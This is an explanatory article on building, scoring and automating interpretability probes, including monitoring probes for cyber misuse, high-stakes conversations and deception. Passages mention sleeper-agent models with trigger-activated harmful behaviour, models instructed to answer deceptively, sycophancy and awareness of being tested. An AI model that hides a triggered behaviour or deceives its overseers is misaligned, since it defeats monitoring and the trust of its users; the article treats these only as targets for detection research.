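# Automating the Use and Analysis of Interpretability Probes in AI Systems

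## What a probe measures and which steps can be automated

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on an AI model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input, to find out what information they carry. A probe might predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true, or whether the person who typed it wants help with a cyberattack. Probing is one of the older methods in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models, and it has also become a practical tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini models, and the findings informed probes that Google has deployed in the public product.

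Fitting a probe takes little effort. Most of the work is in collecting and labelling examples, running the model on them, comparing sometimes hundreds of candidate probes, and working out what the best one detects. Researchers now automate much of this with software, and increasingly with other language models, which can write examples, interpret results or choose the next experiment. How much of the work can be automated depends on what a probe measures.

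### Activations and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 of them. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received, so the vector h after layer l, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is a running total:

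h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is the value of this total for one token at one layer. In models of this size, it has several thousand entries. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but a few layers later the activations differ because attention has added information from the surrounding words.

Reading such a vector one entry at a time seldom works, because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes this to networks representing more features than they have units. A probe therefore weighs all the entries of an activation at once.

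### The linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w contains one weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score w·x + b into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability p that the concept is present.

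As an example with three-entry vectors, take w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5 and x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.4). The score is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, which is the probe's estimated probability that the concept is present.

Training means finding values of w and b that give good probabilities on labelled examples. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

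where the label y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. In the worked case the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, if the concept really is there, and −ln 0.25, or 1.39, if it is not. Confident mistakes cost the most. Each training step then shifts w in proportion to (y − p)x and b in proportion to (y − p). With y = 1 and a full-sized step, the weights become (2.2, −0.95, 0.6) and b becomes −0.25. The same activation now scores 1.56, a probability of 0.83. Only w and b change; the model under study stays frozen.

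Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing anything. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. Belinkov (2021) traces related work on word vectors back to 2015 in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's general form and weaknesses.

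Alain and Bengio also pointed out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, which makes it easy to automate. The search cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, so nobody needs to supervise the fitting. Overfitting does need attention, because a probe with several thousand weights and a few hundred training examples can match its training labels by chance. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and score the probe on held-out examples.

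### Scoring a probe

To turn probabilities into decisions, someone has to set a threshold above which the probe flags an example. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of positive cases that it misses. As the threshold rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same.

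AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If a probe scores three positive examples at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones at 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. A probe with a fairly high AUROC can still make many errors if the threshold is poorly chosen. At a threshold of 0.5, this one misses one of the three positives and wrongly flags one of the two negatives.

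A high score may also reflect the probe's own capacity to memorise. Belinkov describes a control, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels of the same form. They subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels to get the probe's selectivity. A probe that reaches 90% on real labels and 85% on arbitrary ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which is one reason researchers usually try linear probes first.

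### Readable and used information

High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes, describes a hypothetical probe that predicts the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the model probably has no use for the count. According to Belinkov, a probe can find information the model doesn't use because researchers train the two separately, and the model's original task plays no part in the probe's training.

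To determine whether a direction found by a probe has a causal effect on the model's output, researchers need to change the activations and observe the output. One such intervention, steering, adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs. For instance, it can change an activation x to x + a‖x‖v, where ‖x‖ is the length of x and a sets the strength. If adding a direction for truthfulness makes the model favour true answers, that direction has a causal effect.

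The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that steers best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. The range started at the plain difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples, and directions further along it increasingly discounted variation within each class. With side effects on unrelated text held equal, the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference than the best ones for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A pipeline that steers with its most accurate probe will therefore tend to use a weaker steering direction than the best one available.

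Another kind of intervention acts on the smaller parts of an activation found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a direction in activation space and a strength on each token. The activation is roughly the sum of these directions times their strengths, so a probe's score also splits into contributions from individual features.

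Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split up a true/false probe in this way in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. Over five repeated runs, the gap between the features high in both rankings and the probe-only features was narrower, at 10.5% against 5.9%. The probe-only features therefore have some effect, but the order was the same in every run.

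Bau Lab sorts the possible combinations of probe and intervention results as follows.

| Probe accuracy | Effect of changing the activations | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Output changes as predicted | Information present and used |
| High | None | Present, but not used for this task |
| Low | Output changes | Used, but not in a form a linear probe can pick up |
| Low | None | Absent, or the search was in the wrong place |

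The second row is less secure than it looks. Barez and colleagues caution that a model may hold redundant copies of the same information, so its output can stay the same after one copy is removed.

Readable information is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A direction derived from simple question pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Such a detector works without an explanation of the mechanism, but a claim about why the model misbehaves would also need an intervention.

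### The steps of a probing study

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) shows most of the usual steps on a small scale.

1. Choose a concept. Wiryadi asked whether a Python function contains a security flaw.
2. Label data. An existing collection supplied functions in pairs, one version before a security fix and one after it, for four types of flaw.
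3. Extract activations. The researcher runs the model over every example and saves the vectors. Each token has its own, so some rule must reduce them to one per example, such as taking the average, the maximum or the last token.
4. Train across layers. Nobody knows in advance where a concept is easiest to read, so the usual practice is to fit a probe at every layer. The numbers grow quickly: *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a study of whether models represent being under test, used six datasets and 80 layers and ended up with 480 probes.
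5. Choose a probe. Wiryadi kept the combination of layer, pooling rule and weight penalty with the best AUROC in cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly holds back part of the training data for scoring. Code from one project never appeared on both sides of a split. The winning layer ranged from 7 to 21 across five models.
6. Interpret it. A probe may have latched on to something that merely accompanies the concept. In Bau Lab's example, a probe for mentions of France learns to detect "Paris".
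7. Check it. On 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data, Wiryadi's probes scored the flawed function above its repaired version in 61–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. That is a real signal, but a modest one. On held-out functions with the familiar types of flaw, the AUROC had been 0.77–0.85.
8. Deploy it. This requires a fixed threshold and a decision about what happens when the probe fires. Wiryadi stopped short of it, since ranking two versions of a function is easier than judging one on its own.

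### Four degrees of automation

The simplest form of automation is a fixed script, which runs set steps with set options. The code for *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent hierarchies, includes one script that generates the dataset, collects the model's responses, trains the probes and runs the interventions. People still choose the concept, the form of the examples, the options to try and the rule for choosing among them. The script applies that rule even if it is flawed. For example, *H-Probes* reports the layer with the lowest error on the test data for each model and probe size. Choosing the layer this way makes the reported error somewhat lower than it would be on fresh data.

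In one-shot analysis, a language model receives fixed experimental results and explains them in a single pass. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used this workflow to study attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and it would also suit probes. The researchers chose a standard set of experiments and ten prompts, their code ran the experiments, and the language model Claude Opus 4.1 used the results to describe what each component does. The model could not run another test if the results were ambiguous, so a person also had to notice when one was needed.

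A search loop is a program that generates many variants, scores each automatically and builds on the best. Kramár and colleagues used one, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to look for better probe designs for Gemini. A person supplies the starting design, the data and the scoring rule. The scoring rule matters most, because the loop builds on whichever designs score highest, even if they do so only because the rule is flawed.

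A research agent is a language model that chooses its own experiments, runs them with tools and revises its hypotheses. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) present HARP in *Retrieval is Enough*. Its agent starts from a single activation, without seeing the text behind it, and searches a database of 26 million activations for similar ones. It proposes a theme from the passages those activations came from, builds a direction for that theme, removes that direction from the original activation and searches again. This loosens what Belinkov counted as a basic limit of probing, that researchers must name a property before they can probe for it.

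The agent works within limits set by the user, who picks the task and attaches a "skill", a short set of instructions on what to look for, when to accept a hypothesis and what to return. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that the agent mostly follows these instructions. More autonomy also doesn't reliably give better answers. Haklay and colleagues also built an agent that designed its own experiments on the same components, and its explanations agreed with those of human experts about as well as the one-shot versions did. Barez and colleagues propose keeping people involved at every stage of an automated analysis to define its scope, adjust its priorities, audit a sample of the explanations, investigate failures and decide what to do with the findings.

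## Preparing labelled examples automatically

A probe can learn to detect anything that accompanies its concept in the labelled examples, so those examples largely determine what it measures. Real conversations that show deception or a dangerous request are scarce, so researchers usually ask a language model to write examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the training data for monitoring probes as almost always synthetic.

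A model that generates examples may write longer, more formal or more dramatic text for one class than for the other. The probe can then learn that difference instead of the concept. This is called label leakage, and much of the work of building a dataset goes into preventing it.

### Defining the concept

Preparing labelled examples starts with a written definition of the concept, because both the model that writes the examples and the model that checks them need one. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They drafted a definition of each concept, then had a language model write examples without seeing the definition. The researchers labelled the examples independently, using the draft and their own intuition. When they noticed they were relying on a criterion missing from the draft, they added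 it. After two or three rounds, they had defined envy as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the subject lacks and wants. This definition excludes plain admiration.

A definition must also specify which part of a text the concept applies to. In Checkervarty's prompts, "high-stakes" applies to the whole situation, while "harmful" applies only to the assistant's reply, even if the user's request sounds alarming.

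Related concepts are easy to confuse. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception, and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers presented as deception probes had in effect been trained on examples of lying. Such a probe may miss deception that relies on true but misleading statements.

### Positives, random negatives and hard negatives

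Checkervarty's basic prompt for generating examples contains a one-line task, a paragraph defining the class, one handwritten example and a request for a batch of new and varied conversations. It also lists 25 openings that the model has already used and should avoid. The model writes positives and negatives in separate batches.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, added an intermediate step. They wanted a probe for conversations that could lead to significant harm, but when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for examples directly, the examples relied too heavily on a few telltale words. So they first had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and type of user. In one pair, the high-stakes situation has a teacher and students finding dead fish near a chemical plant, and the low-stakes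 one has them trying to revive interest in a school compost scheme. They then had GPT-4o turn each situation into a message, telling it what tone, language, style and length to use and to keep the two messages as similar as possible.

Random negatives are texts on any subject other than the probe's concept. They are easy to collect, and a probe needs some because most of the text it will run on has nothing to do with its concept. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that, for spam and dishonesty, training on all the available negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 when there were 1 to 10 positives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain nearly disappeared.

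A probe can reject random negatives by topic alone. If every negative for envy is about train timetables, a probe that detects "people and their feelings" will score perfectly. Hard negatives, which resemble the positives but lack the concept, help prevent this. They can be made by rewriting positives. *PoolBench* (2026) uses the same passage for both classes and removes or replaces the words that mark the concept. For the concept of contrast, it replaces "but" with a neutral link. A language model can also make the smallest edit that flips a label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), the model changes only the subject, action or setting of a sentence to alter its logical relation to a second sentence.

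When a concept concerns the assistant's reply, positive and negative examples can share the same user message. Most of Checkervarty's test pairs for harmful replies have this form, and a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance on them. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used negatives that resemble positives to train a probe for sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with a false claim. In 29% of their negatives, the user was right and the assistant honestly agreed, so a probe that detects only agreement would misclassify these examples.

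Software can also search for hard examples. Checkervarty had language models write conversations that an existing probe would misclassify, while a judge model supplied the correct labels. Each conversation that the probe misclassified went into the next round of training, along with a minimally edited version from the opposite class. Ten rounds of this, using a description of the test conversations, raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of these probes beat the best one trained on ordinary prompted data for the same concept, so a good description of the conversations may help more than an adversarial search.

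### Relabelling, duplicates and the split

A model asked for an example of envy does not always produce one. Abdelwahab and colleagues therefore labelled every example using a second prompt, which gave only the concept's definition and asked whether the text implied the concept. They kept a pair only if its two members received opposite labels. But GPT-4o both wrote and labelled the examples, so the labelling could miss errors caused by its misunderstanding of the concept. Checkervarty's test pairs for instruction-following had to pass checks by two models from different companies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

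McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each example's stakes, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. They dropped examples with middling stakes (4 to 7) or low confidence. This gives cleaner labels, but it also removes borderline cases that will come up in deployment. They filtered their test data in a similar way, so their scores measure performance on fairly clear cases.

A pipeline should remove near-copies within the training set as well as between training and test data. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real emails, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the researchers suspect the probes began to overfit to GPT-4o-mini's style.

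The final step is to split the data by source, so that all examples from one template go in the same set. A random split would often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, which would then contain little new material. The same rule applies to other shared material. Checkervarty split the pairs for harmful replies by the user's first message, and Bajwa and Poesio held out whole facts.

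### Keeping the label out of the wording

Abdelwahab and colleagues took their templates from old books unrelated to the four concepts. They collected 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, and had GPT-4o imitate the structure of each passage twice, once with the concept and once without. For example, a line in which Miss Anstice wants "the girls to understand this" became one passage about Jake aiming for a million followers (ambition) and another about Sarah needing her followers to see something (no ambition). The researchers changed the setting, such as sport or politics, every five examples. They also used word stems to find and discard any pair that named the concept or a close synonym. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

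One of their own results suggests that the wording still revealed a lot about the concept. They trained a probe on the average of the token vectors at layer 0, before the model has processed any context. This average roughly records which words occur, but not their order. The probe identified ambition with 87% accuracy in Llama-3-8B, while probes on the last token in the middle and final layers reached 91–92%. The researchers take this as a sign that simple averaging can detect a concept in a short text. They also show that averaging fails on stories of 32 sentences, where the last-token probe's score still rises and falls with the concept. The result on longer stories is good evidence that the last-token probe detects more than vocabulary, but the 91–92% accuracy alone would not have been. Control tasks don't settle the question either, because a vocabulary detector also drops to chance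 when its training labels are shuffled.

McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem with their training data, on which a classifier using only word counts reached 88.9% accuracy. Words like "crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, while "delightful" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. They removed examples dominated by such words, but this kind of filtering may achieve little. Checkervarty removed the examples that were easiest to classify by vocabulary from sets produced by the adversarial search, and the average effect on AUROC was indistinguishable from zero.

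Instructions can leak the label too. Bajwa and Poesio produced honest and deceptive versions of the same statement by telling the model in its system prompt that it was an honest or a deceptive assistant. Because the system prompt contains the label, they trained the probe only on tokens from the reply, which were 7 of the 56 tokens in their example. This excludes the word "deceptive" from the probe's training tokens, but attention may have carried information about it into the reply's activations. Partly for such reasons, they rely on test sets built in other ways.

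### A probe that learns length

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for messages that ask for legal advice. A language model writes 100 positive and 100 negative examples. The positives are 40 to 60 words long because the model fills in the background of each dispute. The negatives, such as questions about opening hours, are 10 to 20 words long. The probe's AUROC on held-out examples is 1.0.

A length-only baseline, which scores each example by its word count, takes a minute to run. Here every positive example is longer than every negative one, so the baseline's AUROC is 1.0, the same as the probe's. This does not prove that the probe uses length, but the test cannot distinguish a probe that detects legal advice from one that detects length.

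Length-matched pairs can. The researcher collects 50 pairs of short messages and 50 pairs of long ones, each with one request for legal advice and one other message of the same length. On this set the length-only baseline has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe, with its old threshold, gives these results:

| Test messages | Number | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short, legal advice | 50 | 2 |
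| Short, other | 50 | 1 |
| Long, legal advice | 50 | 49 |
| Long, other | 50 | 48 |

The probe flags 97 of the 100 long messages and 3 of the 100 short ones. Its accuracy is 51%, and its false positive and false negative rates are both 49%. The remedy is to train a new probe on matched pairs and to measure the lengths of the texts in them, since a model told to write equally long texts may not do so.

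Real datasets have this flaw as well. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary chat. The median test question had 248 characters and the median chat prompt had 113. To control for length, Devbunova sorted the test questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat prompts for each bin. The probe then learned format instead. When a language model rewrote chat prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Adding rewritten chat prompts and conversational test items to the training data cut this error to 7.2%.

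The model sometimes filled in answers while rewriting, which caused another leak. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, so the leak hid part of the problem.

A suspicious correlation can also be a false alarm. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined scores from attention heads that might track either unfair answers or just answer length. In the original data, length and fairness were so closely related that one predicted the other with an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.996. The researchers predicted that length would explain the scores, and the pooled results of a new experiment seemed to support this, with a correlation of −0.758. But that correlation came from differences between groups of answers to different prompts, whose average lengths differed about 38-fold, and the researchers eventually rejected the length hypothesis.

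Baselines for length and special tokens, which *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* also used, test only the shortcuts that someone has already thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for other shortcuts in text classifiers. It looks for simple features that correlate with a label, checks them on held-out data, and then tests whether the classifier relies on them.

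### From generated tests to real conversations

Even with a careful split, the measured accuracy may not carry over to truly unseen data. Abdelwahab and colleagues warn of this because their training and test examples come from the same model and the same prompts.

Probes trained on synthetic examples can perform worse on data from other sources. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes cases, using about 8,000 synthetic messages and activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data but averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, which included chatbot conversations, medical notes and social-media posts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%.

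The probes had learned more than vocabulary, since a classifier based on word statistics did far worse on the outside data. Single words could still mislead them. One probe flagged a harmless question from someone who had picked up a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the results, so a small real sample is an easy way to reduce the effect of this kind of distribution shift.

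In a follow-up, Checkervarty reused four of the six outside datasets to test how many synthetic examples a probe needs. When the prompts used to generate the examples described the kinds of conversation in the test, probes on Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT detected high stakes with an AUROC of 0.91–0.93 after training on 80 examples and 0.93–0.95 after training on 590. When the prompts gave only a general definition, 590 examples produced an AUROC of 0.84–0.90. These figures are slightly inflated because a small set of examples from the same sources as the test was used to decide when to stop training.

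Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed several times as many examples. The reason was coverage. Examples of one kind of high-stakes conversation also taught the probe about the others, whereas examples of unjustified refusals taught it little about replies that contradict a source. Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning a dataset with K kinds of conversation. Train a probe on one kind, measure its AUROC on the others, and call the average T. The whole set then needs about

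R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. With real examples of instruction-following, K was 6 and T was 0.59, so R is 5.1. One kind needed about 17 examples to achieve half of its eventual improvement, which predicts 87 for the mixed set; the measured number was 75. With generated examples the rule was less accurate, giving 3.0 where the measured ratio was 6.3. It is useful for deciding between dozens and hundreds of examples, but not for much finer choices.

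### Errors by the labelling model

Wrong labels in the test data put a ceiling on the score. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, and these errors have nothing to do with the probe's own, a probe with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Abdelwahab and colleagues' labelling prompt agreed with human labels on 92% of examples for both investigation and democracy. With 8% of labels wrong, a perfect probe has a measured accuracy of 92%, and a probe that is right 95% of the time scores 87.8%. For balanced classes, the highest possible AUROC is also 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues kept only pairs with opposite labels, which probably removed some of the errors, so the highest possible scores may be above 92%.

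Systematic errors are harder to notice because they can raise the probe's test score. If the labelling model marks every mention of an emergency as high-stakes, the probe can learn to do the same, and those errors will count as correct if the same model labels the test data. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, since GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data.

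Checkervarty found signs of both problems in ToolACE, a reused dataset of conversations with tool-using assistants. Probes trained on synthetic data plateaued at an AUROC of about 0.82 on ToolACE, compared with 0.96 or more on the other three datasets. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed the disputed examples, it rejected about a fifth of the labels. But probes trained directly on the four datasets averaged 0.981, so the ToolACE probe must have scored at least 0.92. Much of the labelling was therefore predictable from the activations, perhaps including some of the mistakes.

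### Where a person should decide

A person should define the concept being labelled, because the definition depends on what the probe is for. A language model can suggest how to distinguish lying from deception, but only the people who will act on the probe's alerts know which of the two they need to detect.

Human labels are most valuable in the test data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research with language models, treats precautions against wrong labels as essential when a model labels the evaluation data, but less pressing when the model labels only training data and the evaluation uses good real labels. Wrong training labels may produce a worse probe, but a test with reliable labels will reveal the problem.

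A person is most needed where people disagree about the label. McKenzie and colleagues' annotators judged 20 examples from each outside dataset. Overall, two annotators agreed on high or low stakes 78% of the time, and an annotator agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. On a set of prompts that often required cultural background knowledge, these figures fell to 58% and 75%. Changing the labelling model won't fix that disagreement, so someone has to sharpen the definition or accept that the concept is vague. A person is also needed when the label depends on facts outside the text. For example, a request for a stock price is routine in most settings, but it can be high-stakes if a trading firm acts on the answer.

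A few hundred reference examples are usually enough to check a labelling model. If the model agrees with people on 92% of 500 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points; with 100 examples, it is 5.3. Abdelwahab and colleagues' students labelled between 397 and 600 examples per concept. The researchers also reviewed 50 new pairs after each change to the generating prompts, but they did not systematically check that all the examples followed their templates. They name full automation of the process as future work.

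Researchers should not tune the labelling prompt on the reference set. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised theirs until it exceeded 90% accuracy on the human-labelled examples. They had first removed the examples that annotators disagreed on or were unsure about, 37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy. The resulting accuracies, 98% for ambition and 93% for envy, are therefore probably somewhat higher than the prompt would achieve on new and less clear-cut text.

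## Training, comparing and choosing probes by automated search

Once the labelled examples are ready, software can train hundreds or thousands of probes on them and keep the one with the best score. This is probably the easiest step to automate, because each probe takes little compute to train and its quality can be scored with a single number. But the best score in a large pool is partly luck, and the score may measure the wrong thing.

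### The basic sweep

A sweep trains one probe for every combination of a few settings, then compares the probes on validation data, examples held back from training and used only to choose a probe. The usual settings are the layer, the rule for turning many tokens into one score, the strength of the weight penalty, and the seed, a number that fixes the probe's random starting weights. The penalty is often a term λ‖w‖² in the loss, so a larger λ gives smaller weights and less overfitting. The seed hardly matters for a linear probe, because its training has a single optimum, but it can matter a lot for a probe with several layers of weights.

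In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a large sweep of this kind to find a probe that detects cyberattack requests, and help with them, in long conversations with Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. They tried every combination of six probe designs, three layers, two amounts of smoothing across neighbouring tokens, three learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and three values of a setting that controls how far training concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens, for a total of 648 configurations. They used validation conversations to choose among these and reported results on 6,282 others, keeping related conversations in the same split.

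Each design was tuned over the same 108 combinations, so none had the advantage of more attempts. Unequal tuning is an easy mistake to make. On a set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an earlier logistic regression, also a linear probe, had 0.94. They attribute the lower score to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. A pipeline that trains every candidate with settings that suit one of them will tend to choose that one.

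Researchers often save time by choosing the layer first and then comparing designs only at that layer. With 80 layers and six designs, this takes 86 probes instead of 480. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 using an early probe design and kept that layer for all the others. However, this shortcut can miss the best combination of layer and design. In the sweep by Alfano and colleagues, layer 26 scored best in validation for three designs and layer 30 for the other three. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a way to avoid choosing a layer by using learned weights to combine the tokens within each layer and then the layers themselves.

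Running the language model takes far more compute than training a probe, so Kramár and colleagues recommend running it once, saving the activations to disk and training every candidate probe on them. They did this for a single layer. Storage and loading time grow with each extra layer, so the advice is less useful for probes that read many layers at once.

The choice of score can affect which probe a search selects. Alfano and colleagues scored their probes on whole conversations and on chunks, which are short passages that each contain one request or action. They used a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%. On chunks, a small recurrent network, which updates a running memory at every token, scored 0.884, while a design that weights tokens by learned attention scored 0.786. On whole conversations, they scored 0.950 and 0.930. The two designs are therefore fairly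 close for a monitor that only has to flag conversations for later review, but the gap on chunks matters much more for a monitor that has to interrupt the model at the right moment.

### Combining token scores

A linear probe gives each token j a score s(j) = w·x(j) + b. The simplest way to combine the scores of a text's n tokens is the mean:

S = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)] / n

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It has two learned vectors, q for the weights and v for the scores:

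S = Σ a(j) · (v·x(j)), where a(j) = exp(q·x(j)) / Σ exp(q·x(k))

The second sum runs over all tokens k, so the weights a(j) add up to 1. A softmax probe works in the same way but derives each token's weight from its own score. The maximum rule keeps only the highest-scoring token:

S = max s(j)

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of r neighbouring tokens, and keeps the highest average:

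S = max over t of [s(t − r + 1) + … + s(t)] / r

Suppose that harmful tokens score 5 and harmless ones −1, that a positive total means an alarm, and that the attention probe has learned a value of q·x of 4 for tokens that look harmful and 0 for the rest. The rules then give these totals for three texts:

| Rule | 10 harmful tokens in a row, 1,000 in all | 10 harmful tokens in a row, 100,000 in all | Harmless text of 1,000 tokens, one of which scores 5 by mistake |
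|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention-weighted | 1.13 | −0.97 | −0.69 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means, r = 10 | 5 | 5 | −0.40 |

The mean misses both harmful texts because they contain far more harmless tokens than harmful ones. Attention catches the shorter text, but in the longer one the 99,990 small weights still add up to more than the ten large ones. The maximum catches both but also raises a false alarm on the harmless text because of a single stray token. Rolling means classify all three texts correctly here, although a long enough harmless text will eventually contain a window with enough stray tokens to cause a false alarm.

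With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, but the maximum score need not equal the score of a vector made from the largest value of each activation entry. Some researchers score that vector, which may mix entries from many tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that this works poorly on ordinary activations, and notes that single entries are unlikely to have a meaning of their own. However, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of company reporting, found that this method was best for detecting social and governance topics, while using only the last token was best for environmental ones.

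Results on the other rules also vary. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean probes did best and the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and the rolling means, with a window of 40 tokens, did nearly as well as the best probes on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may decide the label. Sadeghi and Becker found the maximum worse than the last token in all six of their comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But they had fitted their probes only on the last token, so the result mainly shows that such probes do not transfer to scoring every token. The best rule for a new concept is hard to predict with confidence, so it makes sense to let software try them all.

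### Searching for new designs with AlphaEvolve

A sweep only covers designs that someone has already thought of. Kramár and colleagues searched for new ones with AlphaEvolve, a search loop in which a language model writes new versions of a program using the best ones so far as examples. They wanted a probe that they could train on short prompts but that would also work on prompts of up to a million tokens, because training on the long prompts cost 22 times as much.

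The AlphaEvolve search started from a short script for an attention probe. Each candidate trained on 70% of the short attacks and short ordinary prompts in the training data, and the other 30% set its threshold. A candidate's score was the largest of several weighted error rates, so a design could improve its score only by reducing that error. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity prompts, and 4 for missed attacks, short or long. A false alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as missing 5% of attacks.

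One large run generated and scored about 2,500 designs. Early on, it arrived at a design that the researchers had also developed themselves and called MultiMax. A small network first transforms each activation into a vector y(j). Several "heads", each with its own learned vector v(h), then pick out their highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

S = Σ max over j of [v(h)·y(j)]

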